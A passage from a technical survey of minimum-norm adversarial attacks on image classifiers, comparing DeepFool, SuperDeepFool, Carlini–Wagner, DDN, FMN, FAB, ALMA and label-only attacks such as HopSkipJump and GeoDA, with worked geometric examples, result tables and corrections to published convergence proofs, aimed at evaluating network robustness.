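In this example, the final search back toward the boundary helps most. DeepFool's direction is only 13 degrees from the best one, and the projection alone shortens the perturbation by just 2%. The projected point is still outside the ellipse, so the loop ends there, even though the boundary is much closer to the starting point. Without the final search, SuperDeepFool would overestimate the distance to the boundary by 38%.

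*On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) proposes searching for the boundary along the gradient at the original image. In this example, that search gives 0.453, the same result as searching back along DeepFool's line.

The direction can matter much more on neural networks than it does for the ellipse. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran both attacks with and without the final search on four CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally and three trained adversarially.

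| Network | DeepFool | DeepFool with search | SuperDeepFool | SuperDeepFool with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial training, first network | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Adversarial training, second network | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Adversarial training, third network | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.09 | 1.04 |

The search shortened DeepFool's perturbations by 15% to 19%. For the ordinary network, this closed less than a third of the gap to SuperDeepFool with search, so most of the excess length came from the perturbation's direction. The search closed about 70% of the gap for the last network. It takes so little computation that it is worth adding wherever DeepFool is still used.

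### What the convergence results guarantee

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give three theoretical results, but none covers the whole algorithm. One, which concerns only DeepFool's steps, assumes that within a ball of radius ε around the input, the gradient has length at least ζ and changes by at most β per unit of distance. According to this result, the steps converge to the boundary if the ball contains a boundary point and ε < (ζ/β)².

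The printed condition cannot be correct, because it limits a radius by (ζ/β)², the square of a length, so whether it holds depends on the units. If ζ/β is 0.5 for pixels from 0 to 1, the condition allows a radius of up to 0.25. For pixels from 0 to 255, ζ/β becomes 127.5 and the condition allows a radius of up to 16,256, which is about 64 on the 0-to-1 scale.

The proof in the appendix has the same problem. It derives εβ²/ζ² as the ratio between successive steps but then assumes that βε/ζ² is below 1, and neither expression is dimensionless. A consistent condition follows from the inequality at the start of the proof. After a step of length s, the remaining score is at most βs²/2, so the next step has length at most βs²/(2ζ). Two points in the ball are at most 2ε apart, so the steps shrink by at least a fixed ratio if ε < ζ/β, without the square.

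Even this correction assumes, without proof, that the path stays inside the ball. Polyak and Tremba show that a radius of (2μ/L)(δ + δ² + δ⁴ + δ⁸ + …) is enough, where δ = L|f(x₀)| / (2μ²) must be below 1. Their constants L and μ play the roles of β and ζ.

The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In the ellipse example, any ball around the starting point that reaches the boundary also contains (1, 0), where the gradient has length 2. Since L is 8, δ is at least 2.36, so the guarantee does not apply. DeepFool still crosses the boundary in one step.

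Repeating the projection without any DeepFool steps provably makes either the perturbation or its angle to the gradient tend to zero. A zero angle does not guarantee that the point is on the boundary. In the ellipse example, repeated projections from DeepFool's end point converge to a point about 0.61 from the original, well outside the ellipse. The proof also does not establish that the perturbation always converges, since its direction could keep drifting while the angle shrinks.

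Brau and colleagues show why the gradient at x̃ is useful. Where the gradient is continuous and nonzero, the gradient at a point close enough to the boundary is almost parallel to the normal at the nearest boundary point. The result does not specify how close the point must be, and it concerns the boundary point nearest to x̃, which may not be the one nearest to x₀.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee, even a local one, for the full SuperDeepFool algorithm, so the evidence for it is experimental.

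### Accuracy and computing cost

The group compared SuperDeepFool with DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack and four newer minimum-norm attacks. Of these four, DDN and FMN adjust the size of the perturbation as they search, ALMA adjusts the weight given to misclassification, and FAB is Croce and Hein's attack. The table gives the median Euclidean length of the perturbations on two 50-layer ImageNet networks, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets.

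| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) |
| FAB | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
| FMN | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| DDN | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |

SuperDeepFool's main advantage over the best of the other attacks is speed. Its median perturbation on the ordinary network is only 0.01 smaller than those of ALMA, FAB and FMN, but it computes 37 gradients, while they compute 100 to 1,000. Compared with DeepFool, it reduces the median by 71% using 14 more gradients.

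Gradient counts are an imperfect measure of computation. DeepFool's 23 gradients on ImageNet are too few to cover the 999 rival classes one at a time, so the count must leave out most classes or treat several gradients as one. SuperDeepFool's advantage is smaller but still substantial when measured by running time on CIFAR-10. On an ordinary network, it took 0.48 seconds, compared with 1.42 to 2.33 for the four newer attacks. On an adversarially trained network, it took 2.93 seconds, compared with 10.25 to 16.21.

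SuperDeepFool does not always find the smallest perturbation. On the robust MNIST network from the previous section, ALMA had the smallest median perturbation, 1.26 compared with SuperDeepFool's 1.37, but it used 1,000 gradients while SuperDeepFool used 52. With only 100 iterations, ALMA's median was four times as large. FMN's median of 1.34 was also slightly smaller than SuperDeepFool's, but FMN succeeded on only 89% of the images, whereas ALMA and SuperDeepFool succeeded on all of them.

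The error in the measured distance varies between networks, so it can distort comparisons of their robustness. The group trained ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Measured with DeepFool, the median distance rose from 0.40 without max-pooling to 0.90 with it. The increase was from 0.16 to 0.21 with SuperDeepFool and from 0.19 to 0.23 with ALMA. Max-pooling apparently made the network somewhat more robust, but it also made DeepFool's estimates much worse, so a researcher using only DeepFool would have concluded that robustness had more than doubled.

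### Adversarial training and curvature

SuperDeepFool needs little computation, which also makes it practical for adversarial training, where new perturbations are needed throughout. In the 60 epochs of fine-tuning described in the previous section, the group allowed at most six iterations per image and limited the perturbations' Euclidean length to 2.6. They compared the fine-tuned network with an existing one trained on DDN examples.

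Their network was 1.8 percentage points more accurate than the DDN network on clean images, and its median distance was 37% to 49% greater under four of the five attacks they tried. Under the DDN attack, for example, the median was 1.02, compared with 0.73 for the DDN network. FMN gave 1.43 for both networks, but other attacks found much shorter perturbations, so this result mostly reflects FMN's weakness on these networks.

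Results were less consistent in fixed-budget tests. The group used AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. The table shows robust accuracy on 1,000 images for each perturbation size.

| Euclidean limit | DDN training | SuperDeepFool training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 78.1% | 83.1% |
| 0.4 | 73.0% | 79.7% |
| 0.5 | 67.5% | 68.1% |
| 0.6 | 61.7% | 63.9% |

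The advantage almost disappears at 0.5, the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The new network's accuracy drops by 11.6 points between 0.4 and 0.5, but by only about 4 points in each neighbouring interval. Such a sudden drop is odd, and the test would be worth repeating before drawing conclusions from any single limit. Under the maximum norm, with a limit of 8 grey levels, the new network reached 38.1% and the DDN network 29.6%.

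Training also made the network's response to its input much less curved. The group measured curvature by the spectral norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. This norm is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes in any direction. Its average was 600 for the ordinary network, 2.86 after DDN training and 0.73 after SuperDeepFool training.

Part of this fall occurred because the gradients became about 25 times smaller. Dividing the Hessian norm by the gradient's length corrects for this and gives averages of 74, 4.3 and 1.7, a reduction of about 45-fold instead of more than 800-fold. This fits earlier findings that robust networks have lower curvature, but it does not show that lower curvature caused the robustness.

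The normalised figure also helps to explain why DeepFool works poorly on ordinary networks. The reciprocal of this figure is roughly the distance over which the gradient could change by its own length in the worst direction. For the ordinary network, that distance is about 0.014, while the median distance from an image to the boundary is about 0.09. A linear approximation at the original image can therefore become unreliable well before the attack reaches the boundary.

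### A faster AutoAttack

Minimum-norm attacks can also speed up fixed-budget tests. If an attack finds a perturbation shorter than the limit, the network has failed on that image and the other attacks can skip it. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced the slowest part of AutoAttack with SuperDeepFool, limited it to ten iterations, and shortened any perturbation that exceeded the limit. They called the result AutoAttack++ and tested it and AutoAttack on six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, at a Euclidean limit of 0.5.

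| Network | AutoAttack: robust accuracy (gradients) | AutoAttack++: robust accuracy (gradients) |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 82.3% (1,259) | 82.1% (600) |
| R2 | 76.1% (1,469) | 76.1% (668) |
| R3 | 63.4% (1,240) | 62.2% (432) |
| R4 | 67.6% (934) | 68.4% (715) |
| R5 | 66.4% (846) | 62.5% (614) |
| R6 | 67.6% (721) | 63.4% (511) |

AutoAttack++ used 23% to 65% fewer gradients. It was slightly weaker on R4, where it failed on some images where AutoAttack succeeded, but about 4 points stronger on R5 and R6. The group also ran SuperDeepFool before all four of the original attacks, which avoids the loss on R4 and was still up to twice as fast as AutoAttack.

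Other papers reduce the computation in different ways. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) chooses which wrong labels to target by assuming that the network is almost linear near the input, instead of relying on its confidence in each label. The attack ran five times faster than AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and it succeeded on the images where AutoAttack did as well as on additional ones. Scionis and colleagues instead build their ensembles entirely from minimum-norm attacks.

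## Other ways to search for the nearest boundary point

Unlike DeepFool, other gradient-based attacks include the perturbation's length in the search. They differ mainly in how they balance keeping the perturbation short against changing the label.

Let i be the label of the input x, and define the margin at a point x′ as

m(x′) = f_i(x′) − max_{j≠i} f_j(x′).

The margin is positive while the label is i and negative once another label has overtaken it.

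### Penalty methods and the price of a new label

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition on the label with a penalty. To give x a chosen label l, they minimised

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

within the pixel limits, where the loss is the network's training error if l were the correct answer. A large c keeps r short but leaves the label unchanged, while a small c changes the label at the cost of a longer r. They solved the problem for many values of c with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that respects limits on each variable. Their paper describes a search for the smallest c that produces the label l. Since c multiplies the length, however, the shortest successful perturbation comes from the largest such c. The method would be exact if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no false minima, but the loss of a neural network is not.

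Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put the weight on misclassification instead. Leaving the pixel limits aside, an attacker who accepts any wrong label minimises

‖r‖² + c · max(m(x + r), 0).

The weight c determines whether the search reaches the boundary. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4), the margin is 10 at the input and falls by 5 per unit of distance along the normal, so the boundary is 2 units away. After a move of length t towards it, the objective is t² + c(10 − 5t), which is smallest at t = 2.5c. With c = 0.4 the search stops halfway. With c = 0.8 it just reaches the boundary, and a larger c gives the same minimum because the penalty is zero from there on. The critical value, 0.8, is the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the squared length rises if the attacker has to lower the margin a little further.

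In general, the value of c needed to reach the boundary is 2‖r*‖ / ‖∇m‖, with the gradient taken at the nearest boundary point. This value depends on both the distance and the slope, so no single c suits every image. Multiplying all the scores by 10 leaves every label unchanged but reduces the required c in the example to 0.08. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* reports that the best values of c for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536. Adversarially trained networks often needed higher values, as the formula predicts for networks with more distant boundaries and smaller gradients.

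Once c is large enough for the minimum to lie on the boundary, raising it much further does not move the minimum but makes it harder to find. The perturbation's length then has little effect on the first steps, which lower the margin as fast as possible, so the search may cross the boundary farther away than necessary. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but its perturbations grew longer. They therefore use the smallest c that works and find it by a modified binary search. In 70% of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best they could get from any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

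Their full attack aims at a chosen label t and also deals with the pixel limits. It minimises

‖p − x‖² + c · max(max_{j≠t} f_j(p) − f_t(p), −κ), where p = ½(tanh(w) + 1),

over a list of unrestricted numbers w. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every pixel of p lies between 0 and 1 whatever w is. The constant κ sets how far ahead label t must be, and is zero in a search for the minimal perturbation.

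Simpler ways of enforcing the limits can interfere with the search. Clipping the pixels after each step disturbs optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps. Clipping them inside the objective gives any pixel past its limit a zero gradient, so it can get stuck there. The change of variables has the smaller drawback that very dark and very bright pixels change slowly. A pixel of value p responds to w at the rate 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but only 0.02 for one at 0.01.

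The choice of loss mattered more. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses, and the worst gave perturbations about three times as long as the best. Losses computed from the softmax probabilities have very different slopes at the start and end of the search. For one of them, the average slope was 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so a c large enough to start the search is about half a million times too large by the end. The target label's score before the softmax rises almost in a straight line between the two images, so a loss computed from scores can use one c throughout.

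The main weakness of penalty methods is that they need a lot of computation, because each value of c requires a new optimisation. When Carlini and Wagner compared losses, they used 20 values of c for each image, with 10,000 steps for each value.

### Adjusting the radius

DDN, the attack that *Decoupling Direction and Norm* introduced, has no penalty weight. It keeps the perturbation at a set length ε and changes ε according to whether the last attempt worked. Each iteration has three parts:

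1. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the current point is misclassified, and by 1 + γ if it is not.
2. From the current point, take a step of length α in the direction that raises the training error fastest.
3. Rescale the whole perturbation to length ε and clip the pixels to their legal range.

By default, ε starts at 1, γ is 0.05, and α falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run. The value of γ is based on the smallest possible change to an ordinary image file, one grey level (1/255) in one entry. A hundred reductions of 5% bring ε from 1 to about 0.006, roughly what the attack needs to find such a change after rounding.

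The ellipse from the previous section shows how an update works. The input is (1, 0.4), the label changes where 4 − x² − 4y² becomes negative, and the true distance to the boundary is 0.444. Suppose α is 0.1 and the search has just crossed the boundary along the gradient at the input, with a perturbation of length 0.453. The direction is the angle between the perturbation and the x-axis.

| Stage | Radius ε | Point | Score | Direction |
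|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.453 | (1.240, 0.784) | just below 0 | 58.0° |
| After one update | 0.431 | (1.216, 0.773) | 0.13 | 59.9° |
| After two updates | 0.452 | (1.216, 0.797) | −0.02 | 61.5° |
| True minimum | 0.444 | (1.147, 0.819) | 0 | 70.7° |

The first update shrinks the radius below the true distance, so the model assigns the original label again. The second enlarges the radius and the label changes again. The two changes in radius nearly cancel, since 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, but the direction has turned by 3.5 degrees towards the best one. Once the direction has settled, the length shrinks slowly, by 0.25% per pair of updates, so closing a gap of 5% takes about 20 pairs.

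*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced an attack called FMN that changes several of these rules. Until it first succeeds, FMN sets the radius to the current length plus m/‖∇m‖, the linear estimate of the remaining distance that DeepFool also uses. For the ellipse, the first radius would be 0.625. After a success, FMN shrinks the radius by a fraction γ and caps it at the length of the shortest successful perturbation so far. After a later failure, it enlarges the radius by γ. Over the run, γ decreases along a cosine curve, which damps the oscillation that persists with DDN's fixed 5%.

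FMN also follows the gradient of the margin, because the training error flattens out when the network is very confident. It shortens a perturbation only when the perturbation is longer than the radius, whereas DDN always rescales it to the radius. This matters little under the Euclidean norm, but constant rescaling hinders the search under norms that favour changing few pixels. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes FMN's settings, describes a variant that starts with an infinite radius, so the radius doesn't restrict the early steps.

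FMN requires choosing step sizes instead of a penalty weight. Pintor and colleagues expect it to converge to a good local optimum if the steps become small enough and the run is long enough. If either condition fails, the search may still be crossing back and forth over the boundary when it ends.

In 2026, Scionis and colleagues used the same idea to turn APGD, a fixed-budget attack in AutoAttack, into a minimum-norm attack. APGD repeatedly steps along the gradient and projects back into a ball of fixed radius. The minimum-norm version starts from the linear estimate of the distance, then adjusts the radius for each image much as FMN does. It keeps its step size proportional to the radius. At set checkpoints, it can halve the step size and return to the best adversarial example it has found.

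### Staying near the boundary

Croce and Hein's FAB attack keeps DeepFool's linear approximation and its rule for choosing the nearest rival class, but it computes the projection within the pixel limits. Suppose an image has two pixels with values 0.9 and 0.5, and the linearised boundary is 4p₁ + 3p₂ = 5.8. The ordinary projection is (1.012, 0.584), whose first value exceeds the maximum of 1. DeepFool clips this to (1, 0.584), which falls short of the boundary because the left side is only 5.752. The exact answer is (1, 0.6), which reaches the boundary by moving the second pixel further. For d pixels, this calculation takes about as long as sorting d numbers. If no legal image lies on the linearised boundary, FAB moves to the legal image closest to it.

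FAB projects both the current point x_t and the original x₀ onto the plane. If d_t and d₀ are the two steps, the next point is

x_{t+1} = (1 − a)(x_t + η d_t) + a(x₀ + η d₀),

clipped to the legal range. The weight a is ‖d_t‖ / (‖d_t‖ + ‖d₀‖), with a cap of 0.1 in the tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Without the factor η, both projections would lie on the plane, and so would any mixture of them. Setting η to 1.05 pushes the point slightly past the plane. The weight is small when x_t is already close to the plane, because the linear approximation is then good at x_t and may be poor at x₀. The cap applies whenever x_t is more than a ninth as far from the plane as x₀ is.

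Each time the label changes, FAB moves the point 10% of the way back towards the original and continues. At the end, it uses three more evaluations to find where the line back to the original crosses the boundary. FAB has no step size to tune, but the standard version needs the gradient of every class at every iteration, and its memory use grows with the number of classes. For ImageNet, Croce and Hein suggest fixing one rival class for each run.

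Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, start from the other side. Their attack, usually called the Brendel–Bethge attack, begins with an image that the network already labels differently, such as the closest one in the dataset. A binary search of at most ten steps between this image and the original finds a point near the boundary. From there, each step s minimises the remaining distance

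‖x₀ − (x_t + s)‖

subject to three conditions: the pixels stay in range, the linearised margin m(x_t) + ∇m(x_t) · s is zero, and s is no longer than a set limit. (The published formula has a sign error in the second condition.) The limit defines a "trust region", the area in which the attacker relies on the linear approximation.

Without the trust region and pixel limits, the best step would end at the projection of the original image onto the linearised boundary. SuperDeepFool takes nearly the same step in full, while FAB gives it a weight of at most 10%. The three attacks use much the same geometric information but differ in how closely their steps follow it.

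Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are most reliable near the boundary, where their attack spends almost all its time. The attack is also easy to tune. Making the trust region 100 times too large or too small changed the results by less than 15%, whereas a tenfold error in the Carlini–Wagner attack's learning rate made its results almost 50% worse. Under the Euclidean norm, Brendel and colleagues' attack usually came close to its final answer within 10 to 20 queries.

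The attack depends more on its starting image than on its settings. Using one setting instead of the best of eight reduced its performance by about 4%. Also using one run instead of five brought the loss to between 15% and 19%. The attack needs a misclassified image to start from, and it must solve a small optimisation problem at each step. Pintor and colleagues consider this problem relatively demanding to compute, while Brendel and colleagues say their solver adds little to the running time.

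### Adjusting the price during the search

Carlini and Wagner's attack completes one optimisation before it tries another c. An augmented Lagrangian method instead updates the price as it goes. It adds to the squared length a penalty with two parameters, the current price μ and a stiffness ρ that controls how sharply the penalty rises when the label has not changed. After a round of minimisation, a classic version of the method replaces μ with

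max(μ + ρm, 0),

where m is the margin at the point the round has reached. If the margin is still positive, the price rises. If the label has changed with room to spare, the price falls.

In the flat example, the boundary is 2 units away and the correct value of the multiplier μ is 0.8. With μ starting at 0.4 and ρ set to 0.1, the first three rounds end at distances of 1.56, 1.80 and 1.91, while μ rises to 0.62, 0.72 and 0.76. Both approach their correct values without a separate search over c.

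Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, found the standard augmented Lagrangian method too slow because each round needs its own minimisation. Their attack, ALMA, instead updates the perturbation and the Lagrange multiplier together at every step. This caused sudden jumps in the multiplier, which made the penalty dominate and the perturbation grow. They therefore smooth the multiplier by mixing 90% of its old value with 10% of the new one. On one MNIST image, this reduced the length of the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71. If the attack has found no adversarial example and the margin has stopped falling, ALMA increases the penalty parameter.

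ALMA also divides the margin by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant then does not change the penalty, so the weight on the penalty does not have to adapt to the scale of the network's output.

ALMA works with any distance that has a usable gradient, including measures of colour difference and perceived similarity, because it never projects onto a ball. But it has more settings than DDN or FAB, and its Lagrange multiplier needs time to settle, which probably explains why it did so badly with only 100 iterations on the robust MNIST network of the previous section.

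*PDPGD* (2021) belongs to the related family of primal-dual methods, which search using two updates. One changes the perturbation to reduce the sum of its length and a weighted penalty for keeping the original label. The other raises the penalty's weight while the label remains unchanged. PDGD, the simpler attack in this family, handles only the Euclidean norm. PDPGD handles the length in a separate "proximal" step, so it also works for other norms, including the number of changed pixels. Under the Euclidean norm, this step shortens the perturbation without changing its direction.

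The methods make different demands on the person running them:

| Attack | What it needs | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Szegedy et al., Carlini–Wagner | A separate optimisation for each c, and a suitable learning rate | Short runs |
| DDN | A starting radius on the right scale | Networks so confident that the training error is flat |
| FMN, minimum-norm APGD | Step sizes that suit the network | Runs that end before the oscillation dies down |
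| FAB | A gradient for every class, or a chosen rival | Many classes, or a boundary far from flat |
| Brendel–Bethge | A misclassified starting image | Starting images that lead to a distant part of the boundary |
| ALMA, PDGD, PDPGD | Rules for changing the price | Runs too short for the price to settle |

### Masked gradients

All these attacks depend on the gradient pointing towards the boundary. In gradient masking, a network has nearby adversarial examples, but its gradients don't help the attacker find them. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes several forms. Gradients "vanish" when they shrink towards zero, "shatter" when the network includes operations with no proper derivative, and become stochastic when the network makes random choices.

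Defensive distillation, a defence that Carlini and Wagner broke, shows how gradients can vanish. The defender trains a network with its scores divided by a "temperature" such as 100, then removes the division after training. The network learns larger scores to compensate for the division. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the scores' absolute values rose from an average of 5.8 to 482. With scores this large, the softmax gives the top label a probability of almost exactly 1, and the other probabilities are often so small that they and their gradients round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Szegedy and colleagues' attack and DeepFool failed on these networks when they used the probabilities, although the boundary was still close. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded because it used the scores.

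Croce and Hein found a similar problem in a CIFAR-10 network trained with a new loss proposed as a defence. Under a limit of 8 grey levels in the maximum norm, projected gradient descent on the usual training error left the network with 90.2% accuracy. Dividing all the scores by a million, which changes no label, reduced this to 12.9%, and larger steps reduced it to 2.5%. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without any adjustment, because its step, like DeepFool's, does not depend on the scale of the scores.

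DDN and FMN divide the gradient by its own length, which helps when the gradient is small. It does not help when the computer has rounded the gradient to zero or when the gradient points the wrong way. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their collection of attacks, all of which use gradients, cannot faithfully evaluate defences that hide gradients. Attacks that use only the network's predicted labels avoid this problem.

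### False minima, restarts and targeted runs

Even with perfect gradients, these methods can stop at a boundary point that isn't the nearest one. If the input in the ellipse example is moved to (0, 0.4), the nearest boundary point is (0, 1), at a distance of 0.6. The point (0, −1) is 1.4 away, but the boundary points around it are all further from the input. An attack that follows the boundary from a misclassified point below the ellipse can therefore stop at (0, −1), with a perturbation more than twice as long as necessary.

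A neural network's boundary can have many false minima, which are points closer to the input than their neighbours but not the closest overall. Croce and Hein note that finding the minimal perturbation is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Exact methods exist for some kinds of network but take too long on large ones. When a gradient-based attack stops, we know only that it found no shorter perturbation nearby.

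Random restarts can lead the search to a different part of the boundary. Carlini and Wagner draw new starting points from a ball around the original image, with a radius equal to the length of the shortest successful perturbation so far. FAB places its starting points on the surface of a ball with half that radius. The Brendel–Bethge attack can restart from a different misclassified image.

Targeted runs instead aim for a different label each time. An untargeted run tends to move toward the class that appears closest at the start, based on a linear estimate that may be wrong. Targeting other labels lets the attack search boundaries that it would otherwise miss.

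Scionis and colleagues measured how much these extra runs were worth by letting a procedure divide a fixed budget among several attacks. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network. At each stage, the procedure chose the addition that brought the estimated robustness curve closest, per query, to the lowest curve that all the attacks together could produce. Up to five random restarts were available for most attacks, and targeted runs against the nine most likely wrong labels for all of them. Under the Euclidean norm, the procedure divided the queries as follows:

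| Total budget | First runs | Random restarts | Targeted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2,300 | 1,700 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 2,800 | 3,000 | 2,200 |
| 12,000 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |

Restarts were worthwhile even with the smallest budget, while targeted runs became worthwhile only with larger budgets. With 12,000 queries, the extra runs used almost three quarters of the total. They were spread across ALMA, PDGD and minimum-norm APGD, so no single attack made the others redundant. The evaluator keeps the shortest perturbation found for each image, so another run can never make the estimate worse.

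## Finding the boundary from labels alone

An attacker who sees only a classifier's labels has no gradient to follow, but can still tell which side of the boundary any image is on. Each request for a label is a query. Online services often limit or charge for queries, so the attacker wants to find a short perturbation with as few queries as possible.

Label-only attacks usually begin with an image that the classifier labels differently from the original x, such as random noise. The straight line between them must cross the boundary. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. After 26 queries, the attacker has located a crossing to within one 67-millionth of the line's length.

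That crossing is usually far away. Liu and colleagues measured a median Euclidean distance of 46.7 for starting points in random Gaussian directions on ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. SuperDeepFool, a gradient-based attack, had a median distance of 0.09 on an ordinary network of the same depth. The ratio of about 500 is roughly what the √d rule predicts for random directions, although the two groups used different images. Nearly all the queries therefore go into improving the direction.

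### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues introduced the first label-only attack that worked on ImageNet networks, the Boundary Attack, in 2017. It is a random walk along the boundary:

1. From the current misclassified image, move a short way in a random direction, staying at the same distance from the original.
2. Move slightly towards the original.
3. Keep the new image if it is still misclassified. Otherwise discard it and try again.

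If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of these steps should stay on the misclassified side. The attack shortens the step when the share is much lower than half and lengthens it when the share is higher. It has converged when only extremely small moves towards the original succeed.

On three ImageNet networks, the median length of the final perturbations was between those of two gradient attacks, 12% to 24% greater than DeepFool's and less than the Carlini–Wagner attack's. But the walk took about 1,200,000 queries per image on ResNet-50, while DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Ten runs on one image ended at two different minima, at similar distances from it, so the walk can stop at a boundary point that is not the nearest.

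### Estimating the normal from random probes

The Boundary Attack wastes information, because a discarded step also shows where the boundary is. Suppose the attacker has a boundary point x_b and queries N nearby points x_b + δu₁, …, x_b + δu_N, where the u's are random directions and δ is a small distance. Let s_k be +1 if the label at the k-th probe differs from the original label, and −1 if it does not. The estimate of the boundary normal is the average

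(s₁u₁ + … + s_N u_N) / N.

On a flat boundary, multiplying by s_k reverses every direction that points back into the original region, so all the directions point out of it. Their components parallel to the boundary are random and tend to cancel, while their components along the normal add up.

The cancellation is slow in many dimensions, because each probe is almost perpendicular to the normal and carries very little information about it. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, give an exact formula for probes at right angles to one another. If θ is the angle between the estimate from q probes and the true direction, the average of cos²θ is

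(1 + 2(q − 1)/π) / d.

A single probe gives 1/d, the value for a random direction. For a 224 × 224 colour image (d = 150,528), the formula gives the following typical values. The last column applies the R / cos θ rule for a flat boundary.

| Probes | Cosine | Angle | Length relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 88.8° | 48 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 86.3° | 15 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 78.1° | 4.9 |
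| 59,000 | 0.50 | 60° | 2.0 |

Halving the perturbation's length takes about four times as many probes, and even with 59,000 probes the perturbation is twice as long as necessary. An attack can do better by reusing information from earlier estimates.

### HopSkipJump

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) builds this estimate into a three-step cycle. The attack finds a boundary point by binary search, estimates the normal there, and moves along the estimate further into the misclassified region. In round t, the step length starts at the current distance from the original divided by √t, and the attack halves it until the new point is misclassified. A binary search from that point back towards the original then finds the next boundary point. The number of probes used to estimate the normal starts at 100 and grows with √t.

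If the probe distance δ is too large, the boundary's curvature distorts the estimate, and if it is too small, all the probes fall on one side, because binary search stops slightly past the boundary. Chen and colleagues set δ to the current distance divided by d, and stop the binary search when the remaining interval is d^(−3/2) of the line. With these choices, the search can still stop as far past the boundary as a typical probe moves along the normal, so on a flat boundary up to 84% of the probes may land on the misclassified side. To reduce the noise from this imbalance, they subtract the average of the s_k from each one.

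These probes are very small. At a distance of 10 from the original, δ is about 0.00007 for the whole image, while one grey level in a single entry is 0.004. Saving the probe as an ordinary image file would round away nearly all of the change, so an attack on a service that accepts only such files needs larger probes.

Chen and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients and suitable step sizes, the perturbation becomes parallel to the boundary normal. A point can meet that condition without being the nearest boundary point, as in the circle example in the first section.

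### GeoDA

*GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) treats the boundary near x_b as flat. If it were exactly flat, the shortest perturbation would run from the original image along the normal at x_b. In each round, the attack estimates this normal and searches from the original image along the estimated direction until the label changes. That point becomes the next x_b.

The ellipse from earlier sections shows how the cycle handles curvature. The input is (1, 0.4), and the first boundary point lies directly to its right, 0.833 away. With exact normals, the next three rounds give distances of 0.497, 0.446 and 0.444. The last distance equals the true minimum to three decimal places.

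Rahmati and colleagues prove convergence assuming bounded curvature and unlimited queries in every round. Let R be the minimal distance and ρ the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the region and touches the boundary, so that the curvature is 1/ρ. If R is less than ρ, the distances converge to R, and the excess over R is eventually multiplied by a constant λ < 1 each round.

For an image inside a spherical region, λ equals (R/ρ)². The published proof gives a smaller value because one equation puts the image ρ + R from the sphere's centre instead of ρ − R. The conclusion that λ is below 1 still holds. However, the proof treats the boundary as a single sphere, so it does not rule out a closer piece of boundary elsewhere.

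When queries are limited, errors in the estimated normals also make the perturbation longer than necessary. Later rounds partly correct the errors of earlier ones, so it is better to save more queries for later rounds. The best schedule multiplies the number of probes by about λ^(−2/3) each round. Rahmati and colleagues chose λ = 0.6 after trials on ten images, which gives each round about 41% more probes than the last.

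### Searching in fewer dimensions

Since d appears in the formula for cos²θ, drawing the probes from a smaller space may save queries. GeoDA can do this by restricting them to low-frequency patterns. The discrete cosine transform represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness to fine texture, and the attacker keeps only the m broadest.

A smaller space helps only if it contains enough of the normal. If it contains a share s of the normal's squared length, the average of cos²θ becomes s(1 + 2(q − 1)/π)/m, which beats the full space when s is greater than m/d. A random subspace contains a share of m/d on average, so it gains nothing. Low-frequency patterns are a better choice because image networks are unusually sensitive to them. Liu and colleagues added noise to one frequency band at a time on 1,000 ImageNet images, and the networks' error generally rose most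 at low frequencies.

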